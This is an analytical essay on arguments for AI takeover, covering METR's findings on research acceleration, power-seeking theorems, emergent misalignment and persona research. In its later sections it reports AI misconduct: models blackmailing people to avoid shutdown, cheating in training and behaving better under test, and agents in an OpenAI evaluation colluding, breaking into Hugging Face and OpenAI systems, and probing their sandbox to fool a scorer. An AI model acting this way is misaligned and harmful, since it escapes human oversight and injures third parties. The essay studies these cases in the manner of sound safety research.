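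More code and more AI-led work don't necessarily mean faster progress. Anthropic has a separate threshold for faster progress, which is met when AI speeds up the company's research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In its August risk report, the company said it did not believe its models had reached this threshold, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, the loop that Good described). Anthropic then invited METR to examine the claim.

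METR spent 11 weeks studying how fast Anthropic's models were improving and published its results on 5 November 2026. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on its own version of Epoch's index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's overall judgment that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. It attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, but found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training without people.

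This does not flatly contradict Anthropic's August report, which covered models that existed in mid-July. But in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He also promised a report with the company's own analysis.

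The figure of two is uncertain. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative from the public version to avoid helping other developers go faster.

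The cause is also disputed. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, does not explain the acceleration. Naam replies that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Both sides could be partly right, because a company can spend more on things other than training compute, such as staff, data and experiments.

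Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates. Those using its best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* People are poor judges of their own productivity, but this figure could be accurate even if overall progress has only doubled in speed. If a project takes six months of coding and six months of experiments, coding 12 times as fast shortens it from 12 months to 6.5, a speed-up of about 1.8. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, similarly argues that other work limits the benefit of faster coding, though he says some of his colleagues disagree with his model.

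In the worked case with a ratio of 0.7, progress becomes about twice as fast after two doublings, since 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. METR's result could therefore reflect the early part of an intelligence explosion or a one-time doubling of the pace from a useful tool. Only several further doublings, each quicker than the last, would distinguish the two. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress within 12 months, but it was not confident about this because its view had changed several times as more information came in.

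### Doubts about an explosion and its timing

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad makes a general case against an intelligence explosion, also called the "singularity". He argues that good ideas get harder to find. For example, doubling the number of components on a computer chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. He also expects bottlenecks and physical limits, and observes that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only steady, linear gains, as in chess.

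The chip figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it covers roughly 20 doublings, so each one took only about 15 per cent more research than the last. If AI capability behaved in the same way, an explosion would need each doubling to make research just over 1.15 times as fast. AI may well behave differently from chips, and bottlenecks could still keep the speed-up below that level. Similarly, whether chess programs have made linear progress depends on the scale, because every additional 400 points on the usual rating scale multiplies the ratio of a player's expected score to the opponent's by ten. Thorstad makes a stronger point when he says that those who predict an explosion have to show that the numbers support one, which nobody had done by late 2026.

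His objection is also limited to an intelligence explosion, which the takeover argument does not require. The first step of the argument is that AI becomes more capable than people, and this could happen through decades of ordinary progress. A slow rise would give people more time to notice and fix problems, so speed matters a great deal for the later steps.

LeCun, who thought in 2023 that AI still lacked a baby's understanding of the world, maintains that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. Hinton thinks they have more room to improve. He said in 2026 that a model could reason from some of its beliefs to a conclusion that contradicts another, then learn by resolving the conflict, without needing much new data. In *The 'godfather of AI' says we're not just creating new beings*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports this argument and Hinton's prediction that AI will surpass the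 best mathematicians within ten years.

Mathematics is a favorable example for Hinton's case because a computer can check a proof. METR's results on judgment suggest that progress is slower when right answers are hard to identify, which gives LeCun's view some support. If LeCun is right, the takeover argument may not apply until a new kind of system is built, and research on today's models may be less useful for predicting how that system would behave.

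Forecasts of when AI will surpass people differ by decades. Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, has extrapolated from Anthropic's internal figures that the company could be close to fully automating its research by the end of 2027. In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, published much later dates. The median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050 and the median top forecaster in 2047, assuming that it arrives before 2100.

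Todd's forecast concerns AI research at one company, whereas the institute asked experts when AI would outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. AI could automate much of the company's research long before it can do that. The institute also surveyed its experts in April and May, before METR's investigation, and has said that the median expert seems to be substantially underestimating progress on tests of AI. That is a reason to expect somewhat earlier dates than the experts gave, but AI also looks more capable on tests than elsewhere.

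## Why a capable AI system might seek power

An AI system could surpass people at every intellectual task and still do only what they ask, so the takeover argument also needs a reason to expect that it would seek power. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defends two claims that most versions of the argument rely on. The *orthogonality thesis* is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, a goal that a system pursues for its own sake. *Instrumental convergence* is the claim that the same instrumental goals are useful for achieving a wide range of final goals. If both are true, a very intelligent machine need not have humane goals, and people can predict some of what it would do without knowing its final goals.

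### Intelligence and final goals

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. That skill can serve any goal. He imagines an AI system whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculate digits of pi forever. These goals look stupid to people, but greater intelligence would still help the system pursue them. Bostrom also thought that such a system would be easier to build than one with human values. He wrote this a decade before ChatGPT, and the claim is less obvious today because developers now train models on human writing.

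The thesis concerns only what is possible, not how likely any particular goal is, and training presumably changes those odds a great deal. In *Instrumental Divergence*, a philosophical critique of Bostrom's argument, Gallow accepts as a fair worry that a system trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to have any of countless other possible goals.

Some people doubt that this is possible, because they expect a sufficiently intelligent being to discover what is right and want to do it. Bostrom answers with the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be superb at planning. Similarly, a machine might lack whatever faculty moral understanding requires and still greatly affect the world.

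The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued in a 2022 article that the case for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. The prediction that AI will surpass people refers to general intelligence, which in people includes the ability to reflect on a goal and reject it, while the orthogonality thesis refers only to skill at finding ways to achieve a goal. A system with only that skill might never become capable enough to escape control, and a system with general intelligence might question a goal such as counting sand.

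The objection shows that the thesis is less obvious for a system with human-like general intelligence than for a chess program, but this is only somewhat reassuring. A system could understand moral reasoning as a fact about people, as a con artist does, without acting on it. And if a system did reconsider its goals, the new ones might not be better for humanity.

### Why different goals lead to the same means

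Money and control over other people and machines help with almost any goal, unlike the taxi in Hinton's airport example, which is no use for writing a report. Bostrom lists five things that are useful for most final goals: staying in existence, keeping the same final goals, thinking better, having better technology and having more resources. A system has a reason to resist being switched off, because it could then do nothing more for its goal. It also has a reason to resist having its goal changed, because it would then stop working for the old one. For software, keeping the goal may matter more than survival, because a copy with the same goal can carry on the work. Bostrom allows that an agent might sometimes change its final goals, for example by adopting promise-keeping as one so that others will trust it in a deal.

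The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had made much the same argument in 2008. He called these tendencies "basic drives" and expected them in any advanced AI system unless its designers explicitly counteracted them. Bostrom agreed with the idea but disliked the word "drive", which suggests an urge. People file tax returns to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other plans, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to file them.

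In Hinton's tax return example, the system doesn't need a drive to dominate. It seeks control for the same reason it calls a taxi, because doing so helps it complete its task. The example is therefore also a reply to an objection that LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador raised in 2019. They argued that people fear domineering machines because they project human nature onto them. Evolution gave humans, as social animals, a drive to dominate, and LeCun and Zador were right that a machine with no such history need not have one.

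LeCun's objection works better as a point about design, because engineers could choose goals for which power is of little use. Gallow describes an AI system whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or improving its own mind would delay the delivery. The more open-ended a goal is, and the further it extends into the future, the more time the system has to benefit from gaining power.

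It is also unclear what "useful" means here. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that the argument needs an account of what promoting a goal means. If it means making the goal more likely to be achieved, we have to specify which alternative we are comparing against. A robot that stops to earn money for a taxi is more likely to reach the airport than if it did nothing, but perhaps less likely than if it had started walking.

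### A case with four end states

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of this reasoning into a theorem. Suppose, as a simple case, that an agent can choose between shutdown and staying on. Shutdown leads to one end state, while staying on lets the agent pick any of three others. The agent's goal is unknown, so each of the four end states gets a random value, drawn in the same way. Each is then equally likely to be the best, and three of the four require staying on, so an agent that always chooses the best end state will stay on with probability 3/4.

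Turner and colleagues count the rearrangements of a single goal, which gives the same answer. The values 1, 2, 5 and 9 can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the 9 in 6 of these, and a state on the "stay on" side gets it in the other 18. In the theorem, "most" goals means most rearrangements of any given goal.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a position roughly as the average value an agent could obtain from it across many possible goals. If each state's value in the small case is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, shutdown is worth 0.5 on average, and the best of the other three states is worth 0.75 on average. Staying on gives the agent more power because it leaves more options open.

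Their original theorem guarantees only that at least half of the rearrangements favour avoiding shutdown. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli raised this to at least three-quarters for an example from the first paper that also has one shutdown state and three states where the agent can remain. The share can be much higher in environments with more possible outcomes. In the video game Pac-Man, a player who dies at once reaches only one "game over" screen, while a player who survives can reach thousands of other outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that perhaps only one goal in a million would make immediate death the best move.

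The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The world has a finite number of states, and what happens next depends only on the current state and the agent's action.
- The agent can see which state it is in and acts optimally, so it never makes a mistake in pursuing its reward.
- Reward depends on which states the agent visits.
- For the result about shutdown, the agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, so temporary gains and losses count for nothing.
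- The options on one side include a copy of the options on the other, once one relabels the states. In the small case, any of the three end states can serve as the copy of shutdown.

Real AI systems don't meet these conditions. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that in most real tasks an agent can't see all the relevant information, and that even superhuman systems rarely act optimally, though they expect their main conclusions to carry over. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes one attempt to close the gap between the theory and real systems. In 2023 Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar argued formally that an agent that has learned a goal compatible with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation.

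The same paper notes that Turner himself has argued that trained systems do not optimise reward. During training, an algorithm uses reward as a signal to adjust the network's connections. The network may end up with habits that earned reward in the past, but it need not seek reward in the future. A proof about the best way to maximise reward is therefore little direct evidence of how a trained network will behave.

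The theorem also does not cover effects on people. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but did not prove, that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that a tendency to avoid shutdown helps to explain why people could not easily stop a system that was already trying to disempower them, but does not show that a system would try to do so.

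### How a system could end up with a wrong goal

Developers do not choose goals at random, so proponents of the argument also have to explain how a system could get an unintended goal. One way is a *misspecified reward*, where the reward favours the wrong behaviour. Thorstad describes a simulated agent that was supposed to water tomatoes. Its reward depended on how few dry tomatoes it could see, so it learned to put a bucket over its head instead of watering.

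The other way is *goal misgeneralisation*. The reward is right, but more than one goal fits the training, and the system learns one that produces the wrong behaviour in other environments. For example, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. Keys were scarce during training, so an agent whose goal was to collect keys would do almost as well as one whose goal was only to open chests. In an environment with plenty of keys, the trained agent collected them and ignored the chests. The agent needed more varied training. A better formula for the reward would not have helped much, because the agent was already rewarded for opening chests.

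Thorstad accepts that such errors happen but doubts that they would be large enough to matter. A system that valued green tea slightly too highly would be misaligned, but nobody would expect it to overthrow humanity as a result. The known examples mostly involve simple systems, and he expects broad training to leave less room for big mistakes. He illustrates this with a thought experiment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an AI system told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives every living person tumours to test treatments. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would do this, and it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

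The answer is good evidence that the model understood what people want from a cancer cure. It is much weaker evidence of what an AI agent would do over a long task, because an agent can understand a wish without acting on it. If the orthogonality thesis is right, even a perfect understanding of human values would not guarantee that a system shared them. Experiments that give models a chance to misbehave are more informative than asking them what they would do.

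A wrong goal might also be hard to find. Researchers still can't read a network's goals from its connections, and a system with a goal that people would reject has a reason to hide it. Developers may therefore be unable to rule out such a goal before releasing the system. Tarsney (2025) says in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that it is unclear whether alignment will be hard.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, is far more certain. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) lists as key points that superintelligence is "very likely" to be goal-oriented and "very likely" to pursue the wrong goals. The tomato and key examples show that training can produce wrong goals in simple systems, but they can't support such a strong claim about superintelligence.

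### What random goals can predict

The theorem's probabilities depend on how one divides the world into states. Thorstad shows this with an imaginary place called Dreamland, which the agent can enter instead of shutting down but can never leave. Dreamland is a large network of harmless states, such as counting different numbers of sheep. If nine Dreamland states replace shutdown in the four-state case, there are 12 end states in all. The best one lies in Dreamland with probability 9/12, or 3/4, so most goals favour entering Dreamland.

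Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorem with two bad options. If they accept the result, they must also accept that developers can make AI safe by offering it a Dreamland. If they reply that a sensible agent would see little difference between one sheep and two, they give up the method of counting states, and with it the support for the original 3/4.

The second reply seems right to me as a matter of common sense, and it does less damage than Thorstad suggests.

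The goals that people or training are likely to produce mostly concern the outside world, which an AI system can affect in more ways if it stays on. Few of these goals distinguish between different ways of being switched off. But this defence assumes something about what the goals are like, and the theorem was attractive because it seemed to need hardly any assumptions about them.

Thorstad also questions whether we can learn anything about a real agent by rearranging goals. Someone who meets an old lady at a crossing could help her, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Most ways of shuffling the values a person assigns to these acts would favour a crime, but a decent person isn't decent by luck, because upbringing doesn't shuffle values, and neither does training. The comparison is fair up to a point, but the two sides disagree about how closely training resembles a good upbringing.

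Gallow assumes, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligent agent has random desires. He assigns each possible outcome a value independent of the others and asks what a rational agent would choose. The agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two courses of action. But he finds three biases when the agent has more than two options or makes a series of choices.

If an agent's desires are chosen at random, one bias in its choices is towards acts that leave less to chance. An act with many possible results has an expected value near the middle, because good and bad results average out, while an act with one certain result can be excellent or terrible for the agent. The best option is therefore more often a predictable one. The effect can be modest. In Gallow's illustration, the agent chooses among three acts with probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

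Another bias is towards keeping its present desires. Suppose an agent can choose between two prizes if it keeps its desires, but will certainly take the first prize if it changes them. Keeping them offers two possible results and changing them offers one. If the three results get their values in the same way, the agent keeps its desires with probability 2/3. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes the idea that rational agents tend to preserve their goals. It argues that an agent that drops a goal does not thereby neglect the means to any goal it still has. This seems true after the change, but an agent that plans ahead compares the results before it decides, when it still has the old goal.

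The last bias is towards acts that allow more choices later. If an agent can take a prize today or wait and choose one of four others, it will probably wait, for the same reason that the agent in the four-state case stays on. This partly confirms what Turner and colleagues found. However, Gallow shows that keeping more choices open can conflict with survival. In one example, an agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Many plans begin with pulling the trigger and only one begins with the safe option, so an agent with random desires will probably pull the trigger.

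Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources. The biases he does find can conflict. For example, improving its own mind may give an agent more choices but make the future harder to predict. Gallow said he had "no idea which of these biases will win out" in such a case. He also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". Someone asked to pick a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither.

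The weakest part of Gallow's model is its assumption that the value an agent places on one future is independent of the value it places on others. An agent that wants paperclips will like nearly every future that contains a lot of them, and money or factories would help bring about many of those futures. Real goals usually have this kind of pattern, which makes resources more widely useful than they are in the model. Gallow reasonably asked critics which probabilities he should use instead, and any answer has to draw on how developers build and train AI systems.

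### How much power, and at what cost

Even if power would help with most goals, an agent may not think it is worth the trouble of getting. Gallow would find a billion dollars useful but isn't trying to become a billionaire, because he values his time more than the money. In the four-state case, suppose the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If staying on reduces the agent's payoff by 0.25, perhaps because people resist, the probability that it stays on drops from 75 per cent to about 50. With a reduction of 0.5, the probability is about 27 per cent.

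One possible reply is that getting power would have only minor drawbacks for a superintelligence. Gallow objects that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so nobody can say what the drawbacks are without knowing the agent's desires. This is a good point about lost time, such as time the agent would rather spend calculating pi. It is less convincing about the risk of failure, which ought to fall as an agent becomes more capable.

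Thorstad distinguishes three easily confused claims: that power would help many agents reach their goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Most people want money, but few rob banks, even when they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. The takeover argument depends on the third claim, and Thorstad thinks its defenders have mostly argued for the first. His analysis builds on a distinction he drew in an earlier working paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*.

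Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to a similar point, that an AI system might want some power without wanting it enough to destroy humanity. States seek power, but they don't destroy every competitor, partly because they may care at least a little about people elsewhere. However, an AI system could take control without wiping out humanity, just as powerful states have often conquered weaker ones they had no wish to exterminate.

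Tarsney gives the most useful account of when to expect power-seeking. He measures an agent's power by the range of *lotteries* it can choose from, where a lottery is a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes. If one position offers every lottery that another does and some extra ones, an agent with a randomly chosen goal is more likely to choose the first position. If that position widens the range in every direction, as more money or computing power might, the agent is practically certain to choose it and would accept at least a small risk to reach it. By this measure, survival, information and resources tend to bring power, though Tarsney admits that real choices rarely meet these conditions.

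Most choices involve trade-offs, so it may be impossible to say which option offers more power. Suppose there are four outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 each for the others. An agent that is happy with every outcome but one prefers the first position, because it is then certain to be happy rather than having a 5/6 chance. If the agent wants only one outcome, it prefers the second, which raises its chance from 1/3 to 1/2. Tarsney proves that this problem is general, so no measure of power can both rank every pair of options and predict what agents with unknown goals will choose.

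The problem mostly disappears when an agent could gain *absolute* power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. No agent of the kind Tarsney considers could do better than that, whatever it wanted, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. He therefore expects the argument to be most useful for predicting behaviour if future AI systems have a good chance of getting that much power. Even then, an agent might not seek it if its prospects were already very good or the attempt would require large sacrifices. If AI systems instead share the world with many others of similar strength, as even the most powerful people do now, seeking power will often be risky and the argument will be much less useful.

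An agent could also be averse to seeking power, as most people are averse to robbing banks. Tarsney replies that if we know nothing about an agent's goals, an aversion to power is no more likely than an attraction to it, so agents would probably still tend to seek power overall. But developers can try to train an aversion into a system, and whether they succeed would be better evidence of how it will behave than any assumption about random goals.

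An agent can gain power without taking it from anyone else. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could have any topping by suggesting it. Each has absolute power over the pizza without reducing the others' power. But when agents want different things and won't give way, one can be sure of getting what it wants only if the others can't prevent it. In that case, an AI system that sought power would have a reason to disempower people, and the reason would be stronger the more its goals conflicted with theirs.

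## Whether systems trained on human writing develop such goals

Developers build AI systems from models that have learned to predict human writing. Whether such a system seeks power may therefore depend partly on what it learns from that writing, just as its stereotypes do. An agent with random desires is useful for testing an argument, but it doesn't capture this influence.

### What a text predictor could inherit

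In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei rejects the claim that powerful AI will inevitably seek power. He says the claim assumes that an AI system pursues one narrow goal by whatever means work best. In his account, pretraining on human writing gives a model a vast range of humanlike characters, or *personas*, and later training mostly selects among them rather than creating a new goal.

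*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), by three researchers at his company, develops this idea. To predict a swindler's letter, a model has to learn something about how swindlers write, and the same goes for saints and customer service staff. Fine-tuning then brings out and refines one of these characters, the helpful assistant. On this account, someone using a chatbot is talking to something like a character in a story that the model is writing. Anthropic's shorter version, *The persona selection model*, adds that human-like behaviour seems to be the default, and that the company would not know how to train an assistant without it.

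Personas could make AI dangerous as well as pleasant. Amodei suggests that science fiction about rebellious machines might lead a model to expect that it will rebel. A model might also take a moral idea to an extreme, for example by deciding that humanity deserves to die because people eat animals. Some people enjoy the idea of being an evil mastermind more than they care about the mastermind's goals, and a model could acquire a similar character. It would then seek control even when control did not help with its task, so the danger would not depend on instrumental convergence.

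Hinton's remark about an AI system that has read Machiavelli concerns skill rather than motive. Such a system's training included thousands of descriptions of how people deceive each other, which would help it manipulate people whatever its goals were but wouldn't give it a reason to.

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that training a system to predict human writing does not make it care about what people care about. A barman can learn to predict what a drunk will say next without getting drunk. Similarly, a model could play a kind assistant very well even if the processes behind its behavior have little in common with human kindness. On this view, training a model to succeed at difficult tasks will give it aims that nobody chose, and its good manners as an assistant are weak evidence of what those aims are.

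The description of language models as "stochastic parrots" by Bender and colleagues suggests a third position. If a language model only produces likely sequences of words, it has no goals, and a chatbot that makes a threat is only repeating threats that people have written. This is a reasonable description of a model that has only been pretrained. It fits an AI agent less well, because developers reward agents for finishing tasks and connect them to tools. An agent that tries one approach after another until it passes a test has a goal in the sense that a chess program does, at least while the test lasts, even if it understands nothing.

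If Amodei is right, different kinds of bad behaviour should appear together, as they do in human characters, and a change of character should alter many kinds of behaviour at once. If a model is better described as a parrot, its behaviour should closely follow its training text and its instructions. Yudkowsky and Soares's view is the hardest to test, because a sincere assistant and a system acting as one would behave the same way in nearly every conversation.

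### Bad advice and hostile answers

The clearest evidence that behaviours come in bundles is from experiments on *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with security holes. The model then gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to code and advocated enslaving humans.

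In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) produced the same effect in four smaller models that anyone can download. They trained each model on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful advice about medicine, law or computer security, and trained other copies on good advice in the same field for comparison. They asked every copy eight open-ended questions, 30 times each, and had another AI model grade the answers. Between 17 and 35 per cent of answers were coherent but misaligned after the harmful training, compared with at most 0.42 per cent after the good training.

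A grader that is itself a language model may make mistakes, though Vetter and colleagues cite a study in which such a grader agreed with human judges more than 90 per cent of the time. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the hostility varied from question to question, and that a model's internal activity before the narrow training could help predict which questions it would later answer badly. This suggests that the training partly brings out something already present in the model.

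In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked inside the models for an explanation. They used a method that splits a network's activity into separate patterns, many of which correspond to recognisable ideas, and compared the patterns before and after the narrow training. One pattern, which they called a "toxic persona", controlled the effect most strongly and could be used to predict which models would show it.

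Vetter and colleagues found similar patterns in their four models and tested the effect of strengthening or weakening them. One pattern normally became active when users tried to talk an assistant into an "evil" mode. When the researchers strengthened it in a model that had received only good training, 62 per cent of the answers became misaligned. Weakening another pattern in a badly trained model reduced the rate of misaligned answers to about 1 per cent. Changing patterns picked at random had almost no effect. However, only about a fifth of the patterns that looked relevant produced misalignment, so looking relevant does not show that a pattern causes it.

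To find out where the patterns come from, the researchers searched a million web documents for the text that activated them most strongly. Many of the results were about villains, domination and abuse, and some were sarcastic blog posts on unrelated subjects. These results seem to support Amodei's account, but fine-tuning on those human-written documents did not reliably make the models hostile. The highest rate of hostile answers was 4.6 per cent, in a run where 32 per cent of the answers were incoherent.

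The same material had more effect after another AI model used it to write new questions and answers. The highest rate was then 10.8 per cent, with 5 per cent of the answers incoherent. In the largest of the models, the rate reached 10.4 per cent, compared with 4 per cent when the questions and answers came from randomly chosen documents and the training settings were the same. Both the subject matter and the form or wording therefore contributed. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing character to the assistant's role, rather than teaching the model a new one. A story about a villain does not present the villain as the one answering the user's questions. The search also can't prove that documents of this kind created the patterns, because the companies behind these models do not publish their training text.

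The takeover argument concerns systems that resist having their goals changed, which should make them hard to correct. Wang and colleagues, however, restored good behaviour in models with emergent misalignment by fine-tuning them on a few hundred harmless examples. The models' hostility was also plain in their answers to questions. The more worrying result is that a developer might cause the problem without noticing. Vetter and colleagues cite experiments in which the cause was a badly chosen reward, or even training on unusual aesthetic preferences.

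### Text about AI

If a model learns characters from text, one of them is "an AI system", and much of what people have written about that character is alarming. Some researchers worry that warnings about an AI takeover could help cause one. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models from scratch that differed only in what their training text contained about AI. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

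One model learned from ordinary web text. For another, the researchers removed most discussion of AI and negative portrayals of other intelligent non-humans from the text. Two more models learned from the ordinary text plus invented documents in which AI systems behaved either badly or well in dangerous situations. These documents made up about 1 per cent of the total and included fake news articles, lectures and science fiction.

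The researchers then gave the models 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI system designs its successor and must choose whether to make it loyal to the developers' goals or to its own. The bad option always offered something useful for many goals, such as resources or continued operation. Of the scenarios, 2,671 came from articles and similar sources, and the invented documents covered situations like these. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents. The table gives the percentage of bad choices before any fine-tuning.

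| Training text | Scenarios with matching documents | Scenarios without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 |
| Most text about AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Extra text about badly behaved AI | 51 | 40 |
| Extra text about well-behaved AI | 9 | 6 |

The good examples had by far the largest effect, which carried over to scenarios that the documents did not cover. The evidence that frightening stories do harm is weaker. A model that answered at random would make the bad choice 50 per cent of the time, so the rise from 45 to 51 could mean that the model became more indifferent between the choices rather than more inclined to make the bad one. The extra bad examples also made no difference to the textbook scenarios. Removing text about AI lowered both figures, which suggests that ordinary writing about AI makes models somewhat more likely to choose badly. But the filter flagged about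 9 per cent of the training text, so it removed a lot besides frightening stories.

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same fine-tuning. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples made bad choices 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the one trained on ordinary text. The model with extra bad examples also did better than the ordinary one. They suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has seen a lot of it, though adding the bad examples only near the end of pretraining could leave a lasting increase in bad choices. Good examples did not protect the models from emergent misalignment.

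Even if every number in the table is correct, the results may be weak evidence of how an AI agent would behave. The test measures what a model predicts an AI assistant would do, and a model trained on more text about benevolent AI could simply be repeating that text. Choosing between two written options is also much easier than carrying one out, and these models were too weak to work as agents. But developers build agents from models that were first trained to predict text. If a model's prediction determines the agent's next command, its prediction of what an AI system would do can affect what the agent does.

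### Blackmail and cheating in tests

Anthropic has tested more capable models in situations where they could gain from behaving badly. Amodei describes one experiment in which Claude learned that it was about to be shut down and sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the shutdown button. Leading models from other developers often did the same. He gives no rates, so Claude's blackmail could have been rare or common.

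Bostrom's argument about self-preservation predicts this result, but the result alone doesn't show that the model prefers to survive. The scenario resembles a thriller, with a threat, a person responsible for it and something to use against that person. A model that is good at continuing stories might continue this one the way thrillers usually go.

Critics have accused Anthropic and others of entrapping their models with such scenarios. Amodei replies that real training may contain similar traps that developers notice only afterwards. That is a fair answer to the claim that the behaviour could occur only in contrived tests, but it doesn't show how often it would occur elsewhere.

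In an experiment that used Anthropic's real training environments, researchers told Claude not to cheat but trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. After it cheated, Claude began to behave destructively in other ways, as if it had concluded that it was a bad person. Anthropic solved the problem by changing the instructions, and now tells Claude to cheat whenever it can because this helps the company understand its training environments. Cheating then no longer implies a bad character, and the wider misbehaviour stops.

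This is hard to explain by reward alone, because cheating was rewarded under both sets of instructions. The instructions changed what cheating meant in the story, which the persona account predicts should matter. The account comes from the head of a company whose method depends on giving its model a good character, so independent replication would be valuable.

Tests can also make a model look safer than it is, because it may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of Anthropic's safety tests as tests. When researchers altered the internal activity of a test model so that it treated the situation as real, its behaviour got worse.

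In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) think that researchers have read too much into results of this kind. They blame vague concepts, fragile datasets and too few experiments that change a suspected cause to see what happens. By that standard, the work on personas is among the stronger evidence, because Vetter and colleagues changed the internal patterns and Tice and colleagues changed the training text. The blackmail test, as Amodei describes it, shows that a behaviour occurs but does not show what causes it.

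### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents broke into a real company during a test run by OpenAI. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the test, which measured whether its models could attack deliberately vulnerable software, with many of their usual safeguards turned off. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Many of their tasks were probably impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed among themselves were among those 198.

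The agents did discuss them, although nobody had given them a way to communicate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. They divided up the work, and one agent handed out hundreds of assignments. About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They gained extensive access to its systems and obtained some private data. Agents later gained control of part of OpenAI's own research network, and OpenAI began stopping the test runs on 19 July.

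METR concluded that when hundreds of agents attacked another company, they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring software worked, so that they could fool it. METR found that they had already worked out how to produce the answers to the test. They had also read a paper about the test, and their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained each answer. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check.

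OpenAI names cheating as a primary cause. It also cites the agents' persistence with impossible tasks, their unauthorised communication and their readiness to adopt each other's goals. During a training run that contributed to the main model, attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems became more common, and the training reinforced them. The reward was misspecified, as it was for the tomato-watering agent, but on a larger scale.

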